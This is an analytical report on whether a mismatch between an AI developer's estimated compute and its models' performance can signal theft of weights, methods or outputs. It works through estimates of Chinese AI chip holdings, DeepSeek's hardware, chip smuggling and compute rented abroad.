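# Mismatch between a rival lab's compute and its model performance as a sign of theft

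## How a gap between compute and performance could point to theft

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to a large AI model, and over the past decade developers who used more of it have generally built better models. Outsiders can estimate a developer's compute and test the models it releases. When a model performs better than they would expect from that compute, some analysts and officials suspect that the developer took a rival's trained model, the knowledge of how to train it, or a large body of its answers. They have mostly suspected Chinese developers, whose access to advanced AI chips the United States has restricted since October 2022. In July 2026 suspicion fell on Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model came close to matching leading American systems with comparatively limited compute, as Yu reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation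 at risk* (2026).

It is puzzling when a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute releases a model only a few months behind the rival's best. Real cases come close to this. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research institute Epoch AI, puts the 2025 compute spending of the American developer Anthropic at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Yet since 2023 Chinese models have trailed the most capable American models of the day by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines many test scores into one number.

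The rival's lag explains part of the gap between its compute and its model's performance. The right comparison for a model seven months behind is the frontier model of seven months ago, which used less compute than today's. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the older frontier model needed a little under half the compute of the current one, so a tenfold gap shrinks to about 4.5-fold. Whether the remaining gap means anything depends on what exactly the analyst has counted.

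### Chips, models and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Analysts count its work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and measure its speed in FLOP per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training, but chips average less than their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Chinese developers get 15 to 35% of peak speed during pre-training.

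Developers own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does this by dividing each chip's peak speed by the H100's. The method leaves out memory and software, which can matter a good deal. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model for users. The totals are also uncertain, even for OpenAI, which is an easy case because it has disclosed the electrical power of its computing fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI in December 2025.

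A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Developers save the weights in files called checkpoints, as *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains. Anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model without training anything, which is why the weights are worth stealing.

Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on examples and tasks to make it useful. The line between the phases is partly a matter of labelling. According to the workshop report, a developer with three training stages can choose to call the last one fine-tuning.

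A short formula links the size of a model to its training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives it as

$$C \approx 6NT$$

where N is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to correct the parameters afterwards. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those active parameters count towards N. A developer can therefore build a very large model and pay for a much smaller one. Take an invented model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 30% of peak speed would finish in about 140 days.

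That sum covers only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also use compute beforehand on experiments, failed runs and generating training data, all of which count as research compute. People often mistake the cost of the final run for the total, as many did with DeepSeek's low reported training cost. Denain and Wu found that final runs took only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Most of the money goes into finding out what works. This research produces a developer's methods, the unpublished know-how for training a model efficiently, which some writers call algorithmic secrets.

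A developer that learns what works from others can skip some of that search and put more of its compute into the final run. If it had a tenth of OpenAI's research and development budget but divided it as MiniMax does, its final runs would still cost about a quarter as much as OpenAI's. This figure is rough because Denain and Wu covered only three companies, had wide error bars, and measured dollars rather than FLOP. The share MiniMax spends on final runs also drops to about 12% without its video models. Even so, comparing two companies' whole chip fleets can give quite a different gap from comparing their final runs.

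### The inference in four steps

The argument for theft starts with an estimate of the developer's compute, which an analyst can base on the chips the developer seems to have or on the published details of the model. The first method assumes that outsiders have found all the chips, including any the developer rents, and know how it divides them among uses. OpenAI, for example, used roughly half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI. The second method assumes that the developer reported the model's parameters and training tokens truthfully and completely. The two estimates can only partly check each other, because the size of a training run does not identify the hardware behind it. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), an assessment of the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models caused alarm that January, calls it "presently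 challenging" to work back from a claimed result to the hardware used.

The next step is to estimate how well a model trained with this much compute should perform. Analysts use scaling laws, which are rules fitted to past models that relate performance to compute. They assume that a rule fitted to other developers' models also holds for this one. *Training Compute Thresholds* noted that the existing laws covered only pre-training compute, a flaw that could be treated as minor in 2024 because post-training used little compute by comparison. The flaw is harder to dismiss now because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, typically need large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns by trial and error. A scaling law for pre-training doesn't predict how much performance that adds.

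The third step is to measure the model's actual performance, which relies on test scores reflecting general ability. Evaluators disagree on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, an American model eight months older, and reported that the gap was widening, while independent measurements showed it to be roughly constant, as The Decoder reported. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. At fourfold annual growth, the difference between a four-month and an eight-month lag is a factor of about 1.6 in compute, so the choice of test alone can make a mismatch noticeably larger or smaller.

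To explain the gap, the analyst works out how many times more compute the model's performance would normally need than the developer seems to have used, then divides by the effect of every known cause. The result is the unexplained factor. For the developer at the start of this section, the gap was about 4.5 after accounting for the lag. If training on a rival's outputs cut the compute it needed by a factor of three, which is a guess for illustration, the unexplained factor would be 1.5. Theft could explain that 1.5, but so could the developer having 50% more chips than anyone had counted.

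This last step is an argument by elimination, and it requires more than the other three. The analyst needs a complete list of other causes and an estimate of the size of each. These estimates must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same saving twice. Even then, a large remainder is evidence of theft only if theft would produce such a remainder more often than ordinary estimation errors would.

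### What could fill the gap

Eight explanations deserve a place on the list:

- The developer has more chips than outsiders have counted, because it smuggled them in or rents them abroad.
- The final training run was larger than the estimate, for instance because the developer left post-training out of its published figures.
- The test scores are inflated, because the developer tuned the model to the tests.
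- The developer's researchers found better methods, or worked out a rival's methods from public information.
- The developer trained its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice known as distillation.
- The developer started from another company's open-weight model and did not say so.
- The developer stole a rival's methods.
- The developer stole a rival's weights and released them as its own, perhaps after some further training.

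Several of these explanations can be true at once. The Decoder reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited Moonshot's small team with making up much of its compute deficit through good research, and also said that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. Some companies also openly use another company's base model. According to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a commentator's newsletter and therefore weak evidence, people in the field attribute China's quick catch-up to DeepSeek's open releases, which give other companies a strong base model so that they can close the remaining gap in post-training. A company that does this can legitimately spend very little on pre-training.

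The case for theft depends on how much of the gap lawful explanations can account for. Epoch AI's essay examined whether a developer's own innovation, the copying of known ideas or distillation could offset a tenfold compute disadvantage. It found no reason to think that the first two favour the developer with less compute by much. Distillation seemed the most promising, and the essay's tentative guess was that it narrows the gap "several times" without closing it. These lawful causes seem to fall short of tenfold, but that doesn't necessarily point to theft. The essay was asking whether developers with little compute can catch up with the frontier, and it concluded that they probably cannot. A model that is some months behind is consistent with that conclusion without any theft.

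### Three things called theft

The word covers three different acts, and they save a developer different things.

A thief who steals weights copies the files of a finished model and needs neither the final training run nor the research that led up to it, so in principle the mismatch between compute and performance could be arbitrarily large. The University of Virginia assessment found no way to determine whether DeepSeek had used stolen weights. It described this as unlikely because there were no secondary signs, but also said that the victim is likely to be the only party to notice such a theft.

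Taking methods means acquiring a rival's unpublished know-how through an intruder, an informant or an employee who carries it to a new job in breach of a duty to keep it secret. The thief still has to train a model, but it saves research compute, and its final training run may also need fewer operations. Much of the same knowledge spreads lawfully as researchers change employers, talk to one another and reconstruct products from public hints. The Virginia assessment found no straightforward way to test for stolen development stages, and it noted that many proprietary systems build on open academic work. If one developer stole its methods and another obtained the same methods lawfully, their compute and test scores would look the same.

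Harvesting outputs means sending a rival's model many questions and training on the answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes distillation as training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and notes that it cannot directly advance the state of the art because the teacher must already exist. Harvesting doesn't involve copying secret files, and the rival sells the answers to the public.

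Whether distilling a rival's model is theft is disputed, both legally and morally. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and American officials accept that the technique has legitimate uses. But they say covert distillation on an industrial scale can amount to theft of intellectual property, as Hamit reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026). On that view, concealment and scale make distillation wrong, but there is no agreed threshold for either. Leading American developers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but a breach of contract is not obviously theft, and those developers trained their own models on a great deal of other people's writing. The Virginia assessment called the acceptability of distillation ambiguous and considered this a more serious problem than the technical difficulty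 of preventing it.

Whether a lab is judged to have committed theft can depend entirely on how theft is defined. According to the same assessment, DeepSeek had likely distilled a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic but was unlikely to have used stolen weights. The assessment can be cited either as a finding that DeepSeek probably stole or in DeepSeek's defence, depending on whether distillation counts as theft.

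## Counting the chips a developer is known to have

Chip makers report their sales, while most AI developers say little about what they buy. Analysts therefore usually start with sales figures and try to trace the chips to developers. This method gives a fairly good total for a country, but a suspicion of theft concerns a single company, for which there is much less evidence.

### From revenue to chips

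Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips. It publishes its revenue every quarter but usually not the number of chips it sold. To estimate that number, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, excluding the cables and switches that connect the chips. It splits that revenue among chip models based on what Nvidia's executives say about the company's results, then divides each model's revenue by an average price from press reports and analysts.

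Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the spring of 2025. Epoch AI puts the price that year at $10,000 to $13,000 each, which gives 350,000 to 460,000 chips. An H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100, so they add up to between 53,000 and 69,000 H100-equivalents.

Prices are a source of error in these counts. For the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips, Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $35,000, although one article reported street prices of up to $69,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers. A server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight chips alone, so an analyst who divides server revenue by the chip price counts too many chips.

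Outsiders have had one chance to check the method, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is somewhat high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell, but good for an estimate of this kind. Huang left China out of both figures, so they don't test the estimates for the H800 and H20. The estimates can also contain bookkeeping mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its count of chip owners that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

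Analysts can sometimes count chips from company filings without knowing prices. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, stated in its 2025 annual report that it had sold 117,436 units. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips for other devices, which left about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Cambricon also disclosed that one customer accounted for 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. Observers widely assume that this customer was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to separate reporting, ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the roughly 25,000 chips Cambricon sold that year, or 80%. Analysts can seldom match a seller's accounts this closely to a particular buyer.

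Buyers occasionally announce their purchases too. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, though it never confirmed that it had. For large American companies, Epoch AI combines such statements with capital spending and analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. It has much less information about China, where it treats the buyers of Nvidia's China-market chips as one group and assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers collectively.

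Trade records do not reliably fill this gap. Nvidia often sells through server makers and other distributors, so the first buyer of a chip may not be the company that uses it. In April 2025, a US House committee asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. The committee asked for Nvidia's own customer information because public sources did not show who ended up with the chips.

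### Huawei's output

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Epoch AI's count of chip sales relies on outside analysts for Huawei, and their estimates disagree. For 2024, most of them put output of the main model, the 910B, at 400,000 to 450,000, but the *Financial Times* reported 200,000. For 2025, the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips across two models, while the US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000. Epoch AI suspects the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei had relied on imported parts.

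Estimates of Huawei's output have also risen over time. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited a reported target of 400,000 chips for 2025. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000 that year. An analyst who used the lower number would have overestimated the mismatch between Chinese compute and the performance of Chinese models.

Another approach is to count what Huawei's suppliers can make. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC etches the chips onto silicon wafers. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in his written testimony *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025) that SMIC's planned capacity of 50,000 suitable wafers a month by the end of 2025 would be enough for millions of Huawei's 910C chips a year if Huawei had all of it. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put the ceiling even higher, at tens of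 millions of dies (individual pieces of silicon) a year. Each 910C contains two dies.

Those ceilings ignore memory. Most advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies make only in small quantities. For 2026, Epoch AI therefore added up the chips that each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 chips that use a slower and more plentiful kind of memory
- 430,000 with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025
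- 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 with other smuggled memory

The result is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million. Counting memory is the more convincing method because memory currently limits production.

Even a correct count overstates what Huawei's chips add to training. ChinaTalk's conversion treats a 910C as about 0.77 of an H100, but Blablová and Rahman report that DeepSeek's tests found about 60% of an H100's performance. They also note that Huawei's software is prone to bugs and crashes, and that ByteDance and Tencent say they plan to use Huawei's chips to run finished models and keep their Nvidia chips for training. A large stock of Huawei chips is therefore little evidence of how large a training run a Chinese developer could manage.

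### The total for China

ChinaTalk put these pieces together in 2026 and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for the whole country.

| Where the compute comes from | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
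| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first two rows, the declared part, make up slightly less than half of the total. ChinaTalk is most confident in the legal purchases because the sellers are public companies. About 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025, make up nearly half of that row. The row includes only about 116,000 H800s, which are far better for training. The other two rows are much less certain, and Epoch AI estimates the smuggled chips alone at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

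China's national total of AI chips is only about 1.3 to 2.2 times what OpenAI alone had in December 2025, based on Epoch AI's range for OpenAI. Dozens of Chinese developers share that total with video platforms, state agencies and everyone else in the country who needs AI chips.

ChinaTalk checked the figure with a second estimate, based on how much compute China's AI services need. It starts with the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running finished models around the clock. Allowing for idle time raises that to 431,000 installed chips, and training adds another 128,000. ChinaTalk then divides the sum by 20%, a guess at the share of all China's AI chips that are in use at any moment, and gets 2.8 million again.

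This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the share were 10% instead of 20%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count idle time twice, since the number it divides by 20% already includes idle chips. Dividing only the chips in use would give about 1.4 million. The author warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

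*The Dark Pool*, from the minor newsletter China AI Dispatch, cites a total of 1,882 exaflops from China's industry ministry as a sign that Western counts have missed a great deal of compute. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. If the ministry used the number format in which an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, its total is roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's count, which excludes chips outside China, is about 1.8 million. On that conversion there is no large hidden reserve to explain, but a different number format would change the result by a factor of two or more.

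A total also doesn't show how good the chips are. Huang has argued that China can compensate for weaker chips by using many more of them, and ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that a single figure gives only partial information. Huang is partly right, because Huawei does link hundreds of chips into one system. But as a training run spreads over more chips, they spend more time waiting for one another, so ten weak chips usually do less training than one strong chip that matches their combined speed.

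### Two companies that disclosed their spending

MiniMax and Z.ai are the best-documented Chinese developers because both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts. They rent most or all of their research compute, so a search for chips they own would have found little, but their listing documents show how much they spent. Denain and Wu report $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025, compared with $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024.

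An analyst can convert those sums into chip counts using Denain and Wu's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 for an hour on one H800. At those prices, MiniMax's money would pay for about 5,400 to 10,700 chips running all year, and Z.ai's would pay for 8,200 to 16,400. Z.ai's figure leaves out any hardware it owns, so the company probably had slightly more chips than this.

Only the total spending comes from the listing documents. To estimate how much went into final training runs, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used for each model the companies had released, mostly from published details, and calculated the cost of renting that much compute. They compared the result with spending one quarter earlier, because a developer pays for training some months before it releases a model. This produced the shares given earlier, 22.6% (about $32 million) for MiniMax and 12.3% (about $27 million) for Z.ai.

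Research compute cost MiniMax more than three times as much as its final runs, and Z.ai about seven times as much. These ratios depend on the developers describing their models honestly. If MiniMax had used twice the compute it disclosed for a model, the extra would appear as research in this calculation. The cost of reinforcement learning is especially uncertain, as Denain and Wu's article gives a utilisation of 5 to 20% for it in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix.

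The documents are more useful for setting an upper limit on MiniMax's training compute. If MiniMax had spent the entire $141 million on one run, at $2 per chip-hour and 25% of peak speed, the run would have used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If MiniMax released a model that seemed to need much more than that, either its accounts would be wrong or it would have had outside help. Few Chinese developers have published enough for an outsider to set a limit like this.

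### DeepSeek's disputed chips

DeepSeek has published nothing comparable, and estimates of its holdings rest on a few sources. The company's own figures cover a single model, DeepSeek-V3, which its technical report says it trained on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, which the report says excludes earlier research and experiments.

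A few days after the stock market reacted to DeepSeek in January 2025, SemiAnalysis published a much larger estimate in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips: about 10,000 H800s, about 10,000 H100s and the rest H20s. DeepSeek had also ordered many more H20s. It shared the chips with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. *DeepSeek Debates* put total server spending at about $1.6 billion.

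A stock of 50,000 Hoppers can have far less computing power than 50,000 H100s. If 30,000 of the chips were H20s, the whole stock would come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in 2021, before the export controls. Those add only about 3,000 H100-equivalents.

The spending estimate is consistent with the chip count. At Epoch AI's prices, the Hoppers and A100s would cost $0.9 to $1.3 billion as bare chips, or $1.2 to $1.8 billion with servers, which add 38%. But Patel and colleagues presumably calculated the spending from their chip count, so it can't confirm that count. According to Allen, SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources.

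Allen's April 2025 testimony repeats SemiAnalysis's chip count, so it isn't a second estimate, though it is often cited as one. Allen also discusses whether DeepSeek told the truth about its hardware. Selling H100s to Chinese companies was never legal, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any it owned. Allen reports that large-scale H100 smuggling was under way by early 2024, and that some Chinese media claimed DeepSeek had trained its later R1 model on H100s. But he also cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow connections between them. An engineer with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to make those improvements. Allen considers this strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s, though it doesn't rule out other chips.

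The House committee's figure isn't independent either. The committee said that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors, and Claims Journal reported that it took this number from SemiAnalysis. The Hoppers and A100s in Allen's list add up to exactly 60,000, which may be how the committee arrived at its figure.

Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, wrote instead that DeepSeek had a cluster of 50,000 H800s, which would be about 50,000 H100-equivalents and twice what Patel and colleagues estimated. This is hard to believe. ChinaTalk counted about 116,000 H800s going to all of China, so DeepSeek would have had to buy 43% of them, ahead of much larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Mok also gives their cost as $50 million, or $1,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H800 sold for. More likely, someone misreported "50,000 Hopper chips" as "50,000 H800s".

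SemiAnalysis's figure is therefore the best available, but it is one firm's estimate from sources nobody else can check. It also doesn't contradict DeepSeek, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them.

### From chips to a training run

Once an analyst has a number of chips, a simple product gives the compute of the final training runs:

$$C = n \times s \times t \times u \times f$$

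Here n is the number of chips, s their peak speed, t the time in seconds, u the utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach), and f the share of all chip time that the developer spends on final runs.

Take the 20,000 H100s and H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek and leave out the H20s, which are poor at training. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Assume a utilisation of 25% and a share of 10%. Then

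$$20{,}000 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \times 0.25 \times 0.10 \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is the compute for all the final runs in the year. If the developer released several models, each got only part of it.

Suppose that the 20,000 is exactly right and only the utilisation and the share are uncertain. Denain and Wu's range for utilisation in pre-training is 15 to 35%. The share is harder to pin down because it combines two unknowns: how much chip time goes to research and development rather than to serving customers or trading shares, and how much of that goes to final runs. If the first is between half and nine-tenths, and the second is between OpenAI's 10% and MiniMax's 23%, the share is between 5 and 20%. The result then ranges from 4.7 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a ninefold spread.

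The share adds the most error, a factor of four from the bottom of its range to the top. Utilisation adds a factor of 2.3, the disagreement over DeepSeek's holdings about two, and chip prices 1.3 to 1.4. Knowing what a developer does with its chips would therefore help more than counting them more carefully, though for a developer that smuggles or rents many of its chips, the chip count could well add more error than the share.

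DeepSeek shows how far off an average share can be. Twenty thousand chips provide about 175 million chip-hours a year, and the reported V3 run used 1.6% of that. An analyst who assumed a 10% share would have expected the year's final runs to use 17.5 million chip-hours, about six times what DeepSeek reported for V3. DeepSeek may have trained other models in the remaining time, lent the chips to High-Flyer's traders, used far more chip time on experiments than its competitors did, or reported less than it used. ChinaTalk suspects underreporting because Chinese developers gain from looking efficient, so it multiplies DeepSeek's figure by 1.5 in its own calculations. DeepSeek may also never have had 20,000 such chips.

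## Smuggled chips and compute rented abroad

A developer can have far more compute than its known chips provide. Smugglers bring chips into China that the United States bars companies from selling there, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. Smuggling breaks US export law, while companies generally treated renting as legal until November 2026.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

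Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. It makes two estimates, one by counting chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains outside China (diversion) and the other by counting chips on sale inside the country (resale). The two should roughly agree, since a smuggled chip has to go through both stages.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nine-tenths of the compute. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that passed it on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at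 least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The other cases are much smaller, and the smallest involved a student carrying six chips.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there, although it also claims that most of the servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware arrived, and anything from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It takes off about another 20% for false or exaggerated reports. Then it adjusts upwards for smuggling that nobody noticed. In simplified form, the calculation is

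$$S = \frac{A \times r}{d}$$

where S is the total smuggled, A the alleged amount that probably reached China, r the accuracy of the reports, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled compute that journalists or authorities have found. Taking the middle of the range for both large cases makes A about 190,000. With r at 80% and d at 25%, S is about 610,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI draws each input at random from a range instead of using a single value, and gets a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

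The detection rate influences this result the most. At 25%, three chips go undetected for every one detected, and at 10%, nine do. If the other inputs stay the same, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and 80% gives 190,000. These are close to the ends of the published interval, so uncertainty about detection alone could produce nearly all of the spread.

Nobody can measure this detection rate without knowing how many chips went undetected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It argues that smuggled chips are easier to detect than to intercept because investigators who catch a repeat offender also uncover that person's earlier deals. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rate for chips is close to the rate for tax evasion. The estimate also depends heavily on which cases have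 been discovered. Without the Supermicro indictment, the same calculation would give only about 270,000, even though the same number of chips would have reached China.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. If 75 vendors each sold 1,600 chips, roughly the middle of both ranges, the total would be 120,000 chips a year. A few very large sellers could push the total much higher. During the ban on H20 sales from April to July 2025, a company called Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million worth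 of chips.

Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors and brokers, and scales up the result to include the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from both, with more weight on the diversion estimate because the indictments contain specific quantities. The result is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval, which makes sense only if the two methods err independently. But five of the smaller cases appear in both lists, and the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may include some of the Supermicro hardware. The interval should therefore probably be somewhat wider.

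### Other estimates and later evidence

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), modelled how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Its median estimate was about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model covered two routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk from server makers and send some of them on to China. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

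ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own projection for 2025. Epoch AI compares these estimates with its own, in H100-equivalents:

| Period | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), from ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), from ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

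Much of the difference comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI counts only about 23% more chips over the two years but 47% more compute, because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the powerful Blackwell generation. The three estimates broadly agree, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took parts of its resale model from the same source.

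Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a comparison published in September 2026 found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smugglers have a reason to mislabel goods leaving Malaysia but much less reason to mislabel them entering China, where selling them is legal. The records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through Hong Kong and only one country lists Hong Kong as the trading partner. Epoch AI therefore says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

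If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the 660,000. Adding this to the earlier total risks double-counting, because some of these servers may well be the ones missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. The records make large-scale smuggling more believable, but they don't show how much of it remained undetected.

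That same month, C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. Chinese government records showed universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million over about six months, and trade data showed 50 shipments worth $13.4 million routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments together come to about 500 chips, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its numbers almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that documents mention explicitly. The records confirm that these routes exist but are of little use for estimating a total.

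Black-market prices suggest that smuggling fell short of demand in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of B300s, among Nvidia's best chips, sold for $2.8 million in China that October and about $600,000 elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, smuggled hardware in the earlier cases typically cost up to twice the manufacturer's price. Developers can still buy such chips at nearly five times the normal price, but few could afford a large cluster.

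### How Chinese companies rent chips abroad

In a rental, a company outside China buys chips, installs them in its own data centre and leases the computing capacity to a Chinese customer. The chips never enter China, and the customer doesn't own them. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan by ByteDance and the cloud company Aolani for around 36,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip. A B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100 by the US government's measure, so the cluster would provide about 82,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the entire Hopper stock that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek. A count of ByteDance's chips in China would not include this cluster.

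Other Chinese companies have made similar deals. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a *Financial Times* report that both companies were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia. But ByteDance also wanted the Malaysian cluster to serve its customers outside China, so not all rented capacity goes into training.

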